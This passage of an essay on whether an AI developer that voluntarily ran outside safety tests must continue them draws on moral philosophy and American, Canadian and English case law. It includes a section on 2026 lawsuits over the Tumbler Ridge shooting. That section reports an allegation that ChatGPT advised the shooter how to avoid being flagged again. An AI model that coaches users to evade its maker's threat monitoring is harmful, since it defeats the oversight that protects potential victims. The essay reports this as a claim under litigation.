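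But Persson and Savulescu give the line no moral weight. They think it absurd that someone could be forbidden to withdraw aid that he was free never to give. Others hold what Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, calls the Standard View, on which a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die. They can give the line moral weight and still often reach the same practical conclusion, because they count withdrawal as allowing death. So philosophers who disagree about what killing is can agree that the developer in variant A is free to stop testing, if it was free never to test and nothing important has changed since it started.

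Merely allowing harm can still be wrong. Woollard imagines a man who takes his own net from under a falling person because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call that murder. Similarly, a developer that drops a cheap test for a catastrophic danger may be acting very badly. But a developer that had never tested anything would be acting just as badly if it declined to run the same test, so this doesn't show that starting creates a duty to continue. McMahan himself doubted that the distinction between doing and allowing could matter much when lives are at stake. In a passage quoted in Stafforini's notes on *doing and allowing*, he found it hard to believe that how someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome.

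### Displacing other helpers

In variant D, something important has changed since the developer started. Suppose the firefighter must hold up his net by hand. A second crew arrives with its own net, sees that he is ready to catch the man, and leaves for another fire. Then his arms get tired and he lets go. He provided the net and it needed his continued effort, so by the rule for the boy at the dike, he merely lets the man fall. But if he had never turned up, the second crew would have stayed and saved the man.

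McMahan proposed a condition in 1993 that addresses this. As Persson and Savulescu quote him, someone who withdraws aid lets the victim die only if he is "not causally responsible" for the victim's need for it. The tired firefighter is partly responsible, because the other crew left because he was there. McMahan later decided that the condition wasn't strictly necessary. Suppose a man infects someone with a deadly disease, keeps him alive by connecting him to his own body, and then disconnects himself. Disconnecting only lets the victim die, but it also allows the earlier act of infecting him to become a killing. Similarly, the firefighter's arrival did no harm as long as he held the net, but it becomes harmful if he lets go before anyone replaces him.

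In variant A, stopping leaves people with the protection they would have had if the developer had never tested, but in variant D it leaves them with less. Stopping in variant D therefore differs from never having begun, even if the developer promised nothing. This holds only if the office would have kept its programme going, closed it because of the developer's tests, and can't restart it before the release. If the office was about to lose its budget anyway, the developer displaced nothing. Officials often have several reasons for closing a programme, so it may be hard to establish that the tests caused the closure.

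Scanlon's principles concern what the developer led the office to expect. Under this argument, the people whom the office was protecting can also have a complaint, even if they expected nothing. Suppose the office closed its programme after reading a single press release. The developer could fairly reply that the office should have called first. That reply wouldn't answer the complaint of someone later killed in an attack, because she had no part in the decision. For the same reason, the office can't simply excuse the developer from testing. It can forgive the inconvenience to itself, but the people it was protecting remain at risk unless somebody takes over the work.

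Even so, the developer only has to continue until it can hand the work over. Owens derived a similar temporary duty from a careless prediction, but here even a developer that has been careful throughout has to continue if it knows that the office has closed its programme. A developer that never knew is hard to blame for failing to give notice, though it would have to act once it found out. Courts have reasoned similarly about people who take on protective work and then abandon it.

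### The all-or-nothing problem

So far the developer has tested or not tested. In practice it usually tests for some dangers and leaves out others, and partial help raises a difficulty of its own. Joe Horton described it in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both your arms, or save both children at exactly the same cost. Horton thought the following claims were plausible:

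1. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is too much to ask.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving the other would cost you nothing more.

But these two claims seem to imply a third, that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to give up your arms only for the other. If you followed the third claim, you would save neither, and both children would die.

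The step to the third claim relies on the plausible principle that you ought to choose a permissible option over a wrong one. The principle works well in conversation, where you may say something nice or say nothing, but it is wrong to say something nasty. So if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing.

Horton kept the principle and gave up the first claim only for people who are willing to lose their arms to save one child. They can't cite that loss as a reason to leave the other child, so they ought to save both. If they won't save both, they ought to save one rather than neither. Someone who is unwilling to lose his arms for either child may still do nothing.

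In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) found two difficulties with Horton's solution. It implies that nobody makes a sacrifice for others beyond the call of duty, since anyone who makes one was willing to make it and therefore had to. It also requires more of generous people than of selfish ones. Suppose two people both keep their arms, one after agonizing over it and the other without a second thought. Horton's view could imply that the first acted wrongly, because they were willing to make the sacrifice, and that the second, who was never willing, did not. Edward, in *Farewell to arms?*, also objects to Horton's solution and challenges a principle that the problem depends on.

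Pummer rejects the principle that leads to the third claim. In his counterexample, you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. You may press neither button. It is wrong to press the first, since the second would also save the foot without harming you any more. But it would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die.

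Pummer replaces the principle with conditional obligations and permissions, which tell people what to do once they have ruled out some of their options. If you save at least one child, you ought to save both. If you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. With three children, you ought to save all three or none, but if you won't save all three, you ought to save two or none. Muñoz and Pummer return to this in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* and question the general idea that you must take an option if it is the only permissible one left. McMahan suggested that saving one child is wrong but not impermissible, and Pummer replied that it is hard to see how an act could be wrong but permissible.

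### Testing for one danger out of two

Suppose the developer runs an outside test for biological weapons before its fourth release, but no test for cyberattacks. The biological test costs a million dollars and delays the release by two weeks. Adding a cyber test would cost another fifty thousand dollars and cause no further delay. This example leaves aside for now any duty that comes from the danger of the model itself. On Horton's view, a developer that is willing to accept the two weeks' delay ought to run both tests. On Pummer's, it may run neither, but if it runs one it ought to run both. Both views still allow a developer that won't run the cyber test to run the biological one. A developer therefore can't justify stopping by saying that its testing was incomplete.

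The parallel holds only if adding the cyber test takes little extra money, time or staff. If the test needed different specialists, another million dollars and another month, it would be a separate sacrifice, and leaving it out would no longer resemble leaving the second child. The developer might also argue that it may spend its own testing budget on whichever danger it likes. Pummer allows that people may have some freedom of this kind, but he doubts that it would justify saving one person when the same sacrifice would save many others. He concedes that his premise is controversial and cites Sinclair's *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018), which examines whether donors who give at all must give where their money does the most good.

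None of this obliges the developer to test its next model. A conditional obligation governs how widely the developer must test if it tests at all, and that condition applies separately to each release. Someone who gave up a year's income to save two strangers last year has no more duty than anyone else to do it again this year. Horton's view even has the strange implication that the developer could escape the obligation by becoming unwilling to test.

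Conditional obligations don't give anyone a reason to begin, either. Philosophy News' *puzzling conditional obligations* illustrates this with promises. Breaking a promise is bad, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. If half-testing were wrong only in the way that breaking a promise is, a developer could avoid the wrong just as well by never testing. The reason to test has to come from the harm that testing prevents. When people condemn a developer for testing only half of what it should, the developer can respond by testing less.

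In Horton's example, rescuing one child doesn't hurt the other, but partial testing can leave some people worse off than no testing would. Suppose that a hundred power companies know the fourth model is coming, and forty of them plan to strengthen their defenses before the release. The developer announces that the model has passed independent safety testing, so thirty of the forty put the work off. Those thirty are now more exposed to a cyberattack than if the developer had tested nothing. The good done by the biological test may still outweigh this harm, but it may not, and someone would have to compare the two.

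The developer can easily correct this kind of false reassurance by saying, "We tested how far this model helps with biological weapons. We did not test how far it helps with cyberattacks." The power companies then have no reason to put anything off. False reassurance is thus mainly a reason to describe the work accurately, a much weaker reason to expand it, and hardly a reason to stop it.

Partial testing can crowd out other testing even when it is accurately labeled. For example, a legislature might drop a bill requiring tests for both dangers because developers already seem to be handling them. A developer whose biological test has this effect is like someone who rescues one child by taking the ladder that another rescuer was about to use to reach both. If the developer could foresee this effect, it should have tested for both dangers or left the work to others. Horton's uncomfortable third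 claim, that it would have been better to do nothing than to do half, is true in this case, but only because the partial help did harm.

Once the legislature has dropped the bill, though, stopping the biological test won't bring the bill back and would leave nobody testing for either danger. Crowding out is therefore a reason not to begin partial work, but also a reason to continue it once others have withdrawn. The developer could repair the damage by adding the cyber test, or by telling legislators, while they can still act, what its testing leaves out.

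### The developer as the source of the risk

All these examples are flawed models of an AI developer because the firefighter and the boy didn't create the danger, whereas the developer builds the model and decides to release it. Suppose that the helpful man in Quinn's example makes furnaces and installs them on his street, and that a faulty one can fill a house with carbon monoxide. For three winters he has inspected each new furnace before lighting it. This winter he lights his neighbor's without inspecting it, and the neighbor dies. It would be no defense that he never promised an inspection, even if he had never inspected a furnace before.

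The installer has a duty to inspect the furnaces because he installed them, and having inspected earlier ones adds nothing to that duty. If developers are in the same position, the test was legally voluntary, because no statute required it, but the developer owed it to people anyway. The three earlier tests are still evidence that the developer knew about the danger, had a way to measure it and could afford to do so, which makes it hard to plead ignorance later.

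The permission to do nothing in Horton's example doesn't apply to a developer either. People may refuse to save the children because saving them would mean losing their arms, and refusing leaves the children in the danger they were already in. A developer that skips the test and releases the model puts people in new danger. For a developer, doing nothing would mean not releasing the model, which would also avoid the cost of the test.

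The duty to stop one's own earlier act from killing someone seems stricter than the duty to rescue and less strict than the duty not to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example discussed by Hanna, in which a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn her victim in the afternoon. She must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning, although normally she ought to save five people rather than one. But she may not drive over an unconscious man on a mountain road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. A developer that discovers a danger in a model it has already released is in roughly her position, without the malice. Before the release, it is better placed than she is because it can still decide not to release the model.

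A developer may object that a criminal, not the developer, would make the weapon. Barry and Øverland distinguish doing harm, enabling it and merely allowing it, and argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it. Releasing a model that a criminal then uses could count as enabling harm. The developer may also object that a rival would release an equally dangerous model next month. Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer who tortures someone to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same if he stays home. The colleague's readiness doesn't make the officer's act any less wrong. Unlike the officer, who knows what he is doing to his victim, the developer may not know whether its model is dangerous.

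That uncertainty is the best reason to doubt that the danger alone decides whether the developer must keep testing. The teapot certainly contains poison, but nobody knows before the test whether the fourth model could help anyone make a weapon. A furnace maker doesn't have to inspect for every imaginable defect. Likewise, if the fourth model is a smaller version of the third, and the third showed no dangerous ability, the developer can reasonably say that due care doesn't require another full outside test. The earlier tests then count against continuing, because three clean results are evidence that the danger is low. They are much weaker evidence if the fourth model is far more capable than the others, because they come from a different sort of system.

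People who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about whether the danger alone requires a test. A promise would still be a reason to test, and so would displacement, provided that the risk was serious enough for the office to have been testing for it. The developer in variant D can't dismiss the closed programme by saying that the danger is unproven, because the office was testing to find out whether the danger was real.

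The other difficulty is that this particular test may not be the only way to address the danger. The furnace maker could fit an alarm instead of inspecting. The developer could keep material about pathogens out of the training data, sell the model only to customers it has vetted, or assume the worst and install the strongest safeguards it has. If each of these would make the model safe enough, the developer must do one of them, but it may choose which. In variant A, it could then replace the outside test with something else, but it couldn't drop the test without replacing it.

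The developer's earlier statements and actions can narrow that choice. In variant B it said it would use an outside test. In variant D the office gave up a programme that produced test results, and better training data wouldn't give it any. Even in variant A, if the developer carries out the replacement in private, the public would have only the developer's word that the new measure works as well, whereas an outside body produced the earlier results. The developer could address this by letting the outside body examine the replacement before the release.

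## Court decisions on voluntary undertakings and relied-on promises

American courts generally don't require people to protect strangers. A strong swimmer who watches a man drown is not liable for the death if he had no part in causing the danger. But courts have long made exceptions for people who promise protection and for people who begin to provide it. They worked out these exceptions in cases about railroads, lighthouses and pensions, and no court seems to have applied them yet to an AI developer that stopped testing its models.

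Lawyers usually take the wording of these rules from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, and courts in different states have adopted different parts.

### Promises that somebody relied on

A contract normally needs an exchange. If an uncle promises his niece a car and she gives nothing for it, she can't sue him when he keeps the car. Promissory estoppel is the exception. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court can enforce a promise without an exchange if four things are true:

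1. The defendant made a promise.
2. The defendant should reasonably have expected the promise to lead the promisee, or a third person, to do something or hold back from doing it.
3. The promise did have that effect.
4. Only enforcing the promise would avoid an injustice.

The Restatement defines a promise as a display of intention that justifies the other person in thinking the speaker has made a commitment. A company that gave the impression of binding itself may therefore have made a promise in law even if it did not intend to be bound, but a forecast or a statement of present plans is not a promise. This definition is closer to Atiyah's view of promising than to Owens's.

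Section 90 also allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires". For example, a court might order the uncle to repay what his niece paid to rent a parking space, but let him keep the car.

*Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959) applied the rule to a company that cut a benefit it had volunteered. In 1947 the directors of a Missouri company resolved that Anna Feinberg, who had worked there for 37 years, could retire whenever she liked on $200 a month for life. She retired about eighteen months later. In 1956 new managers decided that the pension was a gift and cut it to $100. A Missouri appeals court made the company pay the full amount because she had relied on the promise by giving up a job that she could no longer replace. Notice of the cut would have done little to undo that loss, and the court in effect imposed a duty to continue the pension.

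Most people who rely on a developer's testing policy are not in her position. An engineer who joined a company because of its policy can look for another job, although he may have lost something by moving. A government office that closed its testing programme can reopen it with enough time and money. In these cases, a court could use its power over the remedy to award the costs of adjusting and leave the developer free to end the policy.

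### Ending a policy that has no end date

In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court addressed how long a company must maintain a policy it adopted voluntarily. In 1986 the telephone company told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, and that it would maintain this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. Sixty former managers sued, and a federal appeals court asked the California court whether the company could end the policy even though no such change had occurred.

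The court decided by four votes to three that the company could end its policy. An employer may end a policy of this kind if the condition has no definite duration and the employer acts after a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and leaves alone any benefits employees have already earned. The dissenting judges thought the company should have to honour the condition it had written.

The White House commitments contain a similar condition, since they are meant to last until regulations replace them and nobody knew in 2023 when that would be. If a court treated the commitments as a contract and followed *Asmus*, a company could withdraw before the regulations arrived, as long as it had kept the commitments for a reasonable time and gave notice. Pacific Bell kept its policy for nearly six years and gave more than five months' notice, whereas a developer that dropped its outside test in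 the week before a release would have done neither.

*Asmus* is a limited guide to safety work. It concerned employment contracts, and the majority reasoned that the managers accepted the new terms by continuing to work for pay. Members of the public do not work for the developer, so they cannot accept new terms that way. The managers also lost only job security, whereas someone protected by a safety policy could die. Still, the decision is the clearest example of a court allowing a company to end an open-ended promise but requiring it to do so decently.

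### Protective work that somebody has begun

A person can be liable under the law of undertakings without having made a promise. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who takes on services for another person that he should recognize as necessary for that person's protection must perform them with reasonable care. If he doesn't, he is liable for the resulting physical harm if his carelessness increased the risk of it or if the other person suffered it because of relying on him.

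Section 324A extends this to third parties. Suppose a building owner hires an inspector who overlooks a frayed elevator cable. An injured passenger can sue the inspector if his carelessness increased the danger, if he had taken over a duty that the owner owed to passengers, or if the owner or the passenger relied on him.

Sections 42 and 43 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts compare the risk with what it would have been without the undertaking. An inspector who overlooks an already fraying elevator cable therefore increases the risk if the owner cancelled a competent inspector because of him, but not if the building would otherwise have had no inspector. Section 43 also counts reliance by "another", so the person who relied need not be the owner or the passenger.

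The commentary to section 323 allows a volunteer to stop helping at any time, unless he has left the other person worse off than before he started. Courts reached this position in cases where people had come to depend on a protection that failed.

In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Stewart* (1930), a train in Cleveland hit a truck in which Stewart was a passenger. The railroad kept a watchman at the crossing, although no statute required one. Stewart knew about him and took his absence from the road to mean that no train was coming. The watchman was in or near his shanty and gave no warning until it was too late. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict for Stewart, reasoning that a railroad that has led travelers to rely on a watchman must take reasonable care that their reliance doesn't become a trap.

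Lawyers often cite the case because its reasoning implies that the railroad could have stopped employing the watchman after taking reasonable care to tell travelers. The court also thought that a traveler who had never heard of the watchman would probably have no claim based on his absence alone. Someone who is hurt after the developer in variant A stops testing, and who never knew it had tested, is in the same position as that traveler.

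New York's highest court went further in *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), finding a duty based on about two weeks of practice. A mother walked her child to school and saw a police crossing guard at a busy Brooklyn intersection each day. She then took a job and let the child walk alone. One day the guard was ill, the police sent no replacement, and a taxi hit the child. The court held the city liable, although the police had promised the mother nothing. They had undertaken to protect a small, known group of children, she had seen them do it repeatedly, and she would have made other arrangements if she had known the crossing would be unguarded.

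So a regular practice can create a legal duty even if no one says it will continue. The duty arose because the mother relied on the practice, not because of how many mornings the guard turned up. Some legal systems give more weight to regularity itself.

The United States Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a public service in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). A tug ran aground on Chandeleur Island, off the Gulf Coast, and seawater damaged the fertilizer on its barge. The owners sued, alleging that the Coast Guard had let the island's lighthouse go dark without checking its equipment or warning ships. The Court allowed the suit to go ahead by five votes to four. It said the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but once it did so and ships relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working. If the light failed, the Coast Guard had to take care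 to discover this and either repair the light or warn ships.

The case is narrower than people sometimes suggest, because the Court was deciding whether a federal statute let people sue the government and took the owners' account of events as true. But it shows that the party that undertakes a service need not know in advance who will rely on it. The Coast Guard did not know of this tug, and any ship might have steered by the light.

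### A duty to the public at large

*H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928) is the decision that most helps a developer. A water company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to supply its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company knew about it but failed to provide enough water pressure, and the fire spread to Moch's warehouse and destroyed it. Moch sued, and New York's highest court held that the company was not liable to Moch.

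In *Moch*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that someone who starts a task can't always abandon it freely. He asked whether the defendant had "launched a force or instrument of harm" or had merely declined to become "an instrument for good", and concluded that the water company had only withheld a benefit. He also worried that if the company owed a duty to everyone in the city who might suffer from a fire, a single fire could ruin it. Courts in a few other states have allowed claims of this kind, but *Moch* is still the standard authority for refusing them.

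Cardozo's test in *Moch* is less favourable to developers than the outcome, because the water company didn't light the fire. A developer that releases a model which can help someone make a weapon has arguably launched an instrument of harm, which puts it closer to the furnace installer than to the water company. *Moch* is a better defence for an outside body that tests models, because that body creates no danger and could be sued by millions of people for missing something.

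The California Supreme Court ruled for a tester of roughly this sort in *Artiglio v. Corning Inc.* (1998). Dow Chemical had researched the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning, a company it partly owned, which later made silicone breast implants. Women who said the implants had injured them argued that Dow Chemical had undertaken safety research and done it badly. The court held that Dow Chemical owed them no duty under section 324A, because its research on silicone compounds in general was too remote from the implants for it to have recognized the work as necessary for the women's protection. An outside body that tests the fourth model just before release, specifically for help with biological weapons, would find it harder to argue that its work was remote.

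### Safety promises by technology companies

Plaintiffs have also used both doctrines against internet companies, and the court in the best-known case treated the two doctrines very differently. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend put up fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers began to arrive at her office. For months, Yahoo ignored her requests to remove the profiles. When a local news programme was about to report the story, Yahoo's director of communications called her and said she would personally take Barnes's statements to the responsible department, which would deal with the matter. Barnes then stopped pursuing her complaint. About two months later the profiles were still up, and she sued.

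In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected Cecilia Barnes's claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed an undertaking to remove posts. Removing posts is a publisher's work, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. But the court allowed Barnes to argue promissory estoppel, because that claim concerned Yahoo's promise rather than its role as a publisher. The court didn't decide whether she should win.

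The court also said that such a promise must be definite enough to serve as an offer of a contract, and that a general policy of monitoring content would not be enough. A named Yahoo executive told Barnes by telephone what the company would do about her own profiles. A sentence in a safety framework about "working with external experts where appropriate" is much closer to the general policy.

*Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) involved a promise to a larger audience. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, told users that it would reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages and ban abusive users. Carson Bride, who was sixteen, received abusive messages through the app and died by suicide in 2020. His family said that the company had ignored their requests to identify the senders and had never intended to keep its promises to any user.

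The Ninth Circuit allowed the family's misrepresentation claims to continue and dismissed their claims that the anonymous design was defective. A company that tells every user it will do something can therefore be sued for not doing it, even if it never promised one person by telephone. However, misrepresentation is a claim of deception that depends on whether the statement was false, so a developer that sincerely announced outside testing and later changed its mind would have a defence that Yolo, on the family's account, did not. Yolo's users had also seen the promise on screen when they began using the app, whereas few people who could be harmed by an AI-assisted attack have opened a developer's policy.

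Section 230 itself probably matters less to the fourth release, because a complaint that a developer failed to test its own model isn't about material that someone else posted.

### The fourth release in court

In variant A, the developer has a practice of testing but has made no promise, so promissory estoppel fails. An undertaking claim is possible but weak, because stopping returns people to the risk they would have faced without any testing. The claim can succeed only if someone, like the mother in *Florence*, saw the practice and changed their behaviour because of it.

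The developer's legal risk depends a good deal on how it stops. The watchman's silence misled Stewart because a silent crossing looks the same whether no train is coming or the watchman is asleep. But if the developer has always published its results before a release, a careful observer will notice when none appear. The missing results would mislead only someone who assumes from the release itself that the model passed. For example, a company that sells custom DNA might relax its screening of orders whenever the developer releases a model, because the earlier ones all passed. One sentence in the release announcement, saying that no outside body tested this model, would warn the DNA company and remove most of the legal risk.

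In variant B, the developer's statement that it would test every release is specific enough to be a promise, but section 90 also requires that someone relied on it. A court would therefore award nothing to the man with the secret in Scanlon's example, or to most members of the public. A hospital that turned down a rival product because of the statement has a better claim, though a court would be more likely to award it the cost of switching than to order the developer to do the testing.

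A government that accepted the promise instead of passing a law has also relied on it in the ordinary sense, but this would be very hard to prove in court. Legislators drop bills for many reasons, no one can measure in money the loss from an unpassed bill, and the legislature can still pass it. A judge would also be reluctant to rule that a company's pledge had taken the place of a statute that was never enacted.

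The reserved right to revise the policy makes the estoppel claim even weaker in variant C, because an official who has read the reservation can't reasonably expect the policy to stay the same forever. But if the developer skips the test in March and amends the policy only in June, someone who relied on the policy in April has a fair argument that the reservation doesn't cover her loss. *Asmus* supports her by analogy, because the court required notice before the change. If the developer instead amends the policy in January, with good notice, she has little claim.

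Variant D is the strongest case for a legal duty, as it was for a moral one, because the developer's tests replaced the office's programme. Under section 43, a person later injured in an attack could have a claim based on the office's reliance, even if there was no promise and she had never heard of the office or the developer.

Even there, two obstacles remain. First, an undertaking must be a service to someone else, and the developer can argue that it tested its own product for its own purposes. A court would be more likely to find a service to the office if the two had corresponded about the tests than if the office had only read about them. Second, sections 323 and 324A cover only physical harm. If the office spends two million dollars rebuilding its team, that loss is purely economic, with no injury to a person or damage to property. The office could recover the money through promissory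 estoppel if the developer had made it a promise. The developer probably made one if it told the office that it could safely close its programme.

Causation is a problem in every variant. An injured person would have to show that the missing test would have prevented the harm, which depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test had an 80 percent chance of finding the dangerous ability, the developer had a 70 percent chance of acting on the finding, and the attacker had a 60 percent chance of failing without the model. Each step is more likely than not. If each figure assumes the earlier steps occurred, however, the chance that the test would have prevented the attack is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 percent, and a civil plaintiff normally has to show more than 50 percent.

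These claims also usually have to wait until someone has been harmed, because negligence law compensates people for harm that has happened, and a slightly higher risk spread over a whole population is not usually an injury for which anyone can sue. Hardly anybody could therefore use the law of undertakings to make the developer run its fourth test before an attack. Running the test afterward would not help the victims, although the prospect of paying damages might persuade other developers to run their own tests.

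An injured person might do better to sue for ordinary negligence than to base her claim on the undertaking. Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care, whether or not he has volunteered anything. Like the furnace installer's neighbor, she could argue that the defendant was careless, in this case by releasing the model untested. She could cite the three earlier tests as evidence without proving that anyone relied on them, but she would still have to prove causation.

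### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Cases now before a federal court in California may show how judges apply these rules to an AI company. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content and not told the police. The company later acknowledged that the shooter had opened a second account.

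The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about what OpenAI's staff concluded in June 2025. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the families' first California suits accuse the company of negligence for not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says the material did not meet its threshold for reporting to the police. No court has made a finding on either version.

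The number of suits against OpenAI has grown quickly. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary based on the court filings, counted seven family suits in April and thirty more on 2 September. The province of British Columbia and the local school board filed another on 21 September. By November OpenAI was asking Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss 41 suits.

Sharma found that the eight counts in the province's complaint have the same headings, in the same order, as the first eight in a suit that the family of the murdered education assistant filed in April. The leading count is failure to warn law enforcement. It relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That duty comes from the relationship between therapist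 and patient, so a therapist owes it even without having volunteered any safety work. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment protects the conversations, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

The fifth count does plead an undertaking: the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI publicly took on detecting threats and referring them to the authorities, and then did so carelessly. Sharma identified reliance by the authorities or the public as the untested element, and the older cases suggest that reliance will be difficult to prove. The plaintiffs would need to show something like a police force that reduced its own monitoring because it expected AI companies to report threats, or a relative who knew of OpenAI's policy and felt reassured when the police did not call.

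The plaintiffs could try to avoid having to prove reliance by arguing that OpenAI increased the danger. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* repeats a report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT advised the shooter, on the second account, how to "never get flagged again". If that is true, it is strong evidence for the separate claim that the product was defective. It is weaker support for the undertaking count, which compares what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had never looked for threats. In that case, the shooter would have had no flags to avoid.

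One of the complaints also cites the 2023 White House commitments. These could help show that OpenAI knew of the dangers of its products and had accepted some responsibility for them. They are a poor basis for a duty to call the police, since they include nothing about referring individual users. A court that followed *Barnes* would want a promise much closer to what OpenAI failed to do.

The province faces a further difficulty because the loss it claims is public spending on policing, health care, counselling, and the demolition and replacement of the school. It calls these costs "extraordinary, non-recurring", wording that Sharma read as anticipating the defence that governments can't recover the cost of public services through negligence law. The families of people who died or were wounded don't face this problem.

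The plaintiffs all complain that OpenAI did its monitoring badly, not that it abandoned a safety practice. A ruling for them on the fifth count would therefore establish that voluntary monitoring brings a duty of care while it lasts, but not that OpenAI has to continue it. After the shooting, OpenAI committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats, as Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reported, and told Canadian officials that it had strengthened how it escalates them. If police in British Columbia now plan around those referrals and OpenAI quietly ends them, the facts of a later case could resemble *Erie* much more closely than the present ones do.

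Judge Corley's order of 3 December 2026 concerned secrecy, not liability. OpenAI had asked her to keep the shooter's conversations under seal. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that she rejected all three of the company's arguments and allowed it to hide only one name and passages that could help someone make weapons. Corley said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. That suggests the judge was paying at least as much attention to how the product behaved as to what OpenAI had undertaken to do.

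She set a hearing for 17 December on whether the cases belong in California. OpenAI wants them heard in British Columbia. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argued in a motion that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are there, along with much of the evidence about causation. A court there would probably apply Canadian law, which makes undertakings central to claims for purely economic loss. In a 2020 case about contaminated meat, the Supreme Court of Canada held that Maple Leaf Foods had undertaken to protect the people who ate its products, not the profits of the sandwich shops that sold them. OpenAI could similarly argue against the province that any undertaking to refer threats was meant to protect people who might be shot, not the public budget.

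## Legal systems in which a regular practice can bind

In the American cases, a practice mattered only because somebody had relied on it, so the developer in variant A was fairly safe. Some other bodies of law give more weight to repetition. A German company that pays its staff a Christmas bonus three years in a row, without reserving the right to stop, normally has to pay it in the fourth year. The developer in variant A has likewise run three tests without reserving that right. Whether the German rule supports a claim to a fourth test depends on why the rule exists. The same is true of the rules that hold governments to their regular practices and states to their announcements.

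### Regular practice in English public law

In English law, someone with no legal right to what a public body has been providing may still have a claim against it, known as a "legitimate expectation". The leading case concerned GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, whose staff had been free to join national trade unions since 1947. In January 1984 the government announced, without consulting the unions, that staff could no longer belong to them. In the House of Lords' *In re the Council of the Civil Service Unions and others* (1984), Lord Fraser said that an expectation can arise from an express promise or from "a regular practice which the claimant can reasonably expect to continue". For 37 years, GCHQ's management had consulted staff before every significant change in their conditions, and he thought this would normally have obliged the government to consult them again.

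The unions still lost because all the judges accepted that national security took priority. Ministers had feared that advance notice would provoke the strikes they wanted to prevent.

Even without the security argument, the staff could have expected only fairly modest protection. They had belonged to unions for 37 years, but none of the judges thought that this entitled them to remain members. Lord Fraser considered the relevant practice to be consultation, so the government would have owed them only one more consultation. Lord Diplock held that people who have long enjoyed a benefit can expect to keep it until the authority has given them a rational ground for withdrawing it and a chance to comment. If the same rule applied to a developer that had tested three models, the developer could stop after giving the people who benefited an explanation and a hearing.

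In *Regina (Niazi) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), the Court of Appeal declined to go as far as Lord Diplock's formula, which, taken literally, would give a hearing to anyone who had enjoyed a benefit for a while. The Home Office had closed a discretionary scheme to compensate victims of miscarriages of justice. The court held that the existence of a voluntary scheme does not create a legitimate expectation that it will continue. The government could therefore withdraw the scheme without notice or consultation, as the New Law Journal's *Criminal litigation* (2008) reported. Lord Justice Laws reasoned that any policy with no end date will continue until somebody has a reason to stop it, so people can predict that it will continue without having been assured that it will. To hold the government to the policy itself, they would need a specific undertaking, directed at a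 particular person or group, that the policy would continue.

This is very close to variant A, and it weakens the argument that the developer must run the fourth test. Suppose a government institute, not the developer, had tested the first three models under a scheme it set up voluntarily. On the reasoning in *Niazi*, even the institute could probably stop before the fourth, and it is hard to see why a private company should owe more on the same facts.

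Variant D looks different because it might be what Drummond, a lawyer who has written about the decision, calls a "secondary case". In such a case, a public body must give notice or consult even though it never gave an assurance. The body's past conduct must have had a "pressing and focussed" impact on an individual or small group with substantial grounds to expect the policy to continue. A single office that closed its own programme because of the tests might qualify, but the public at large would not.

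### How settled a practice must be

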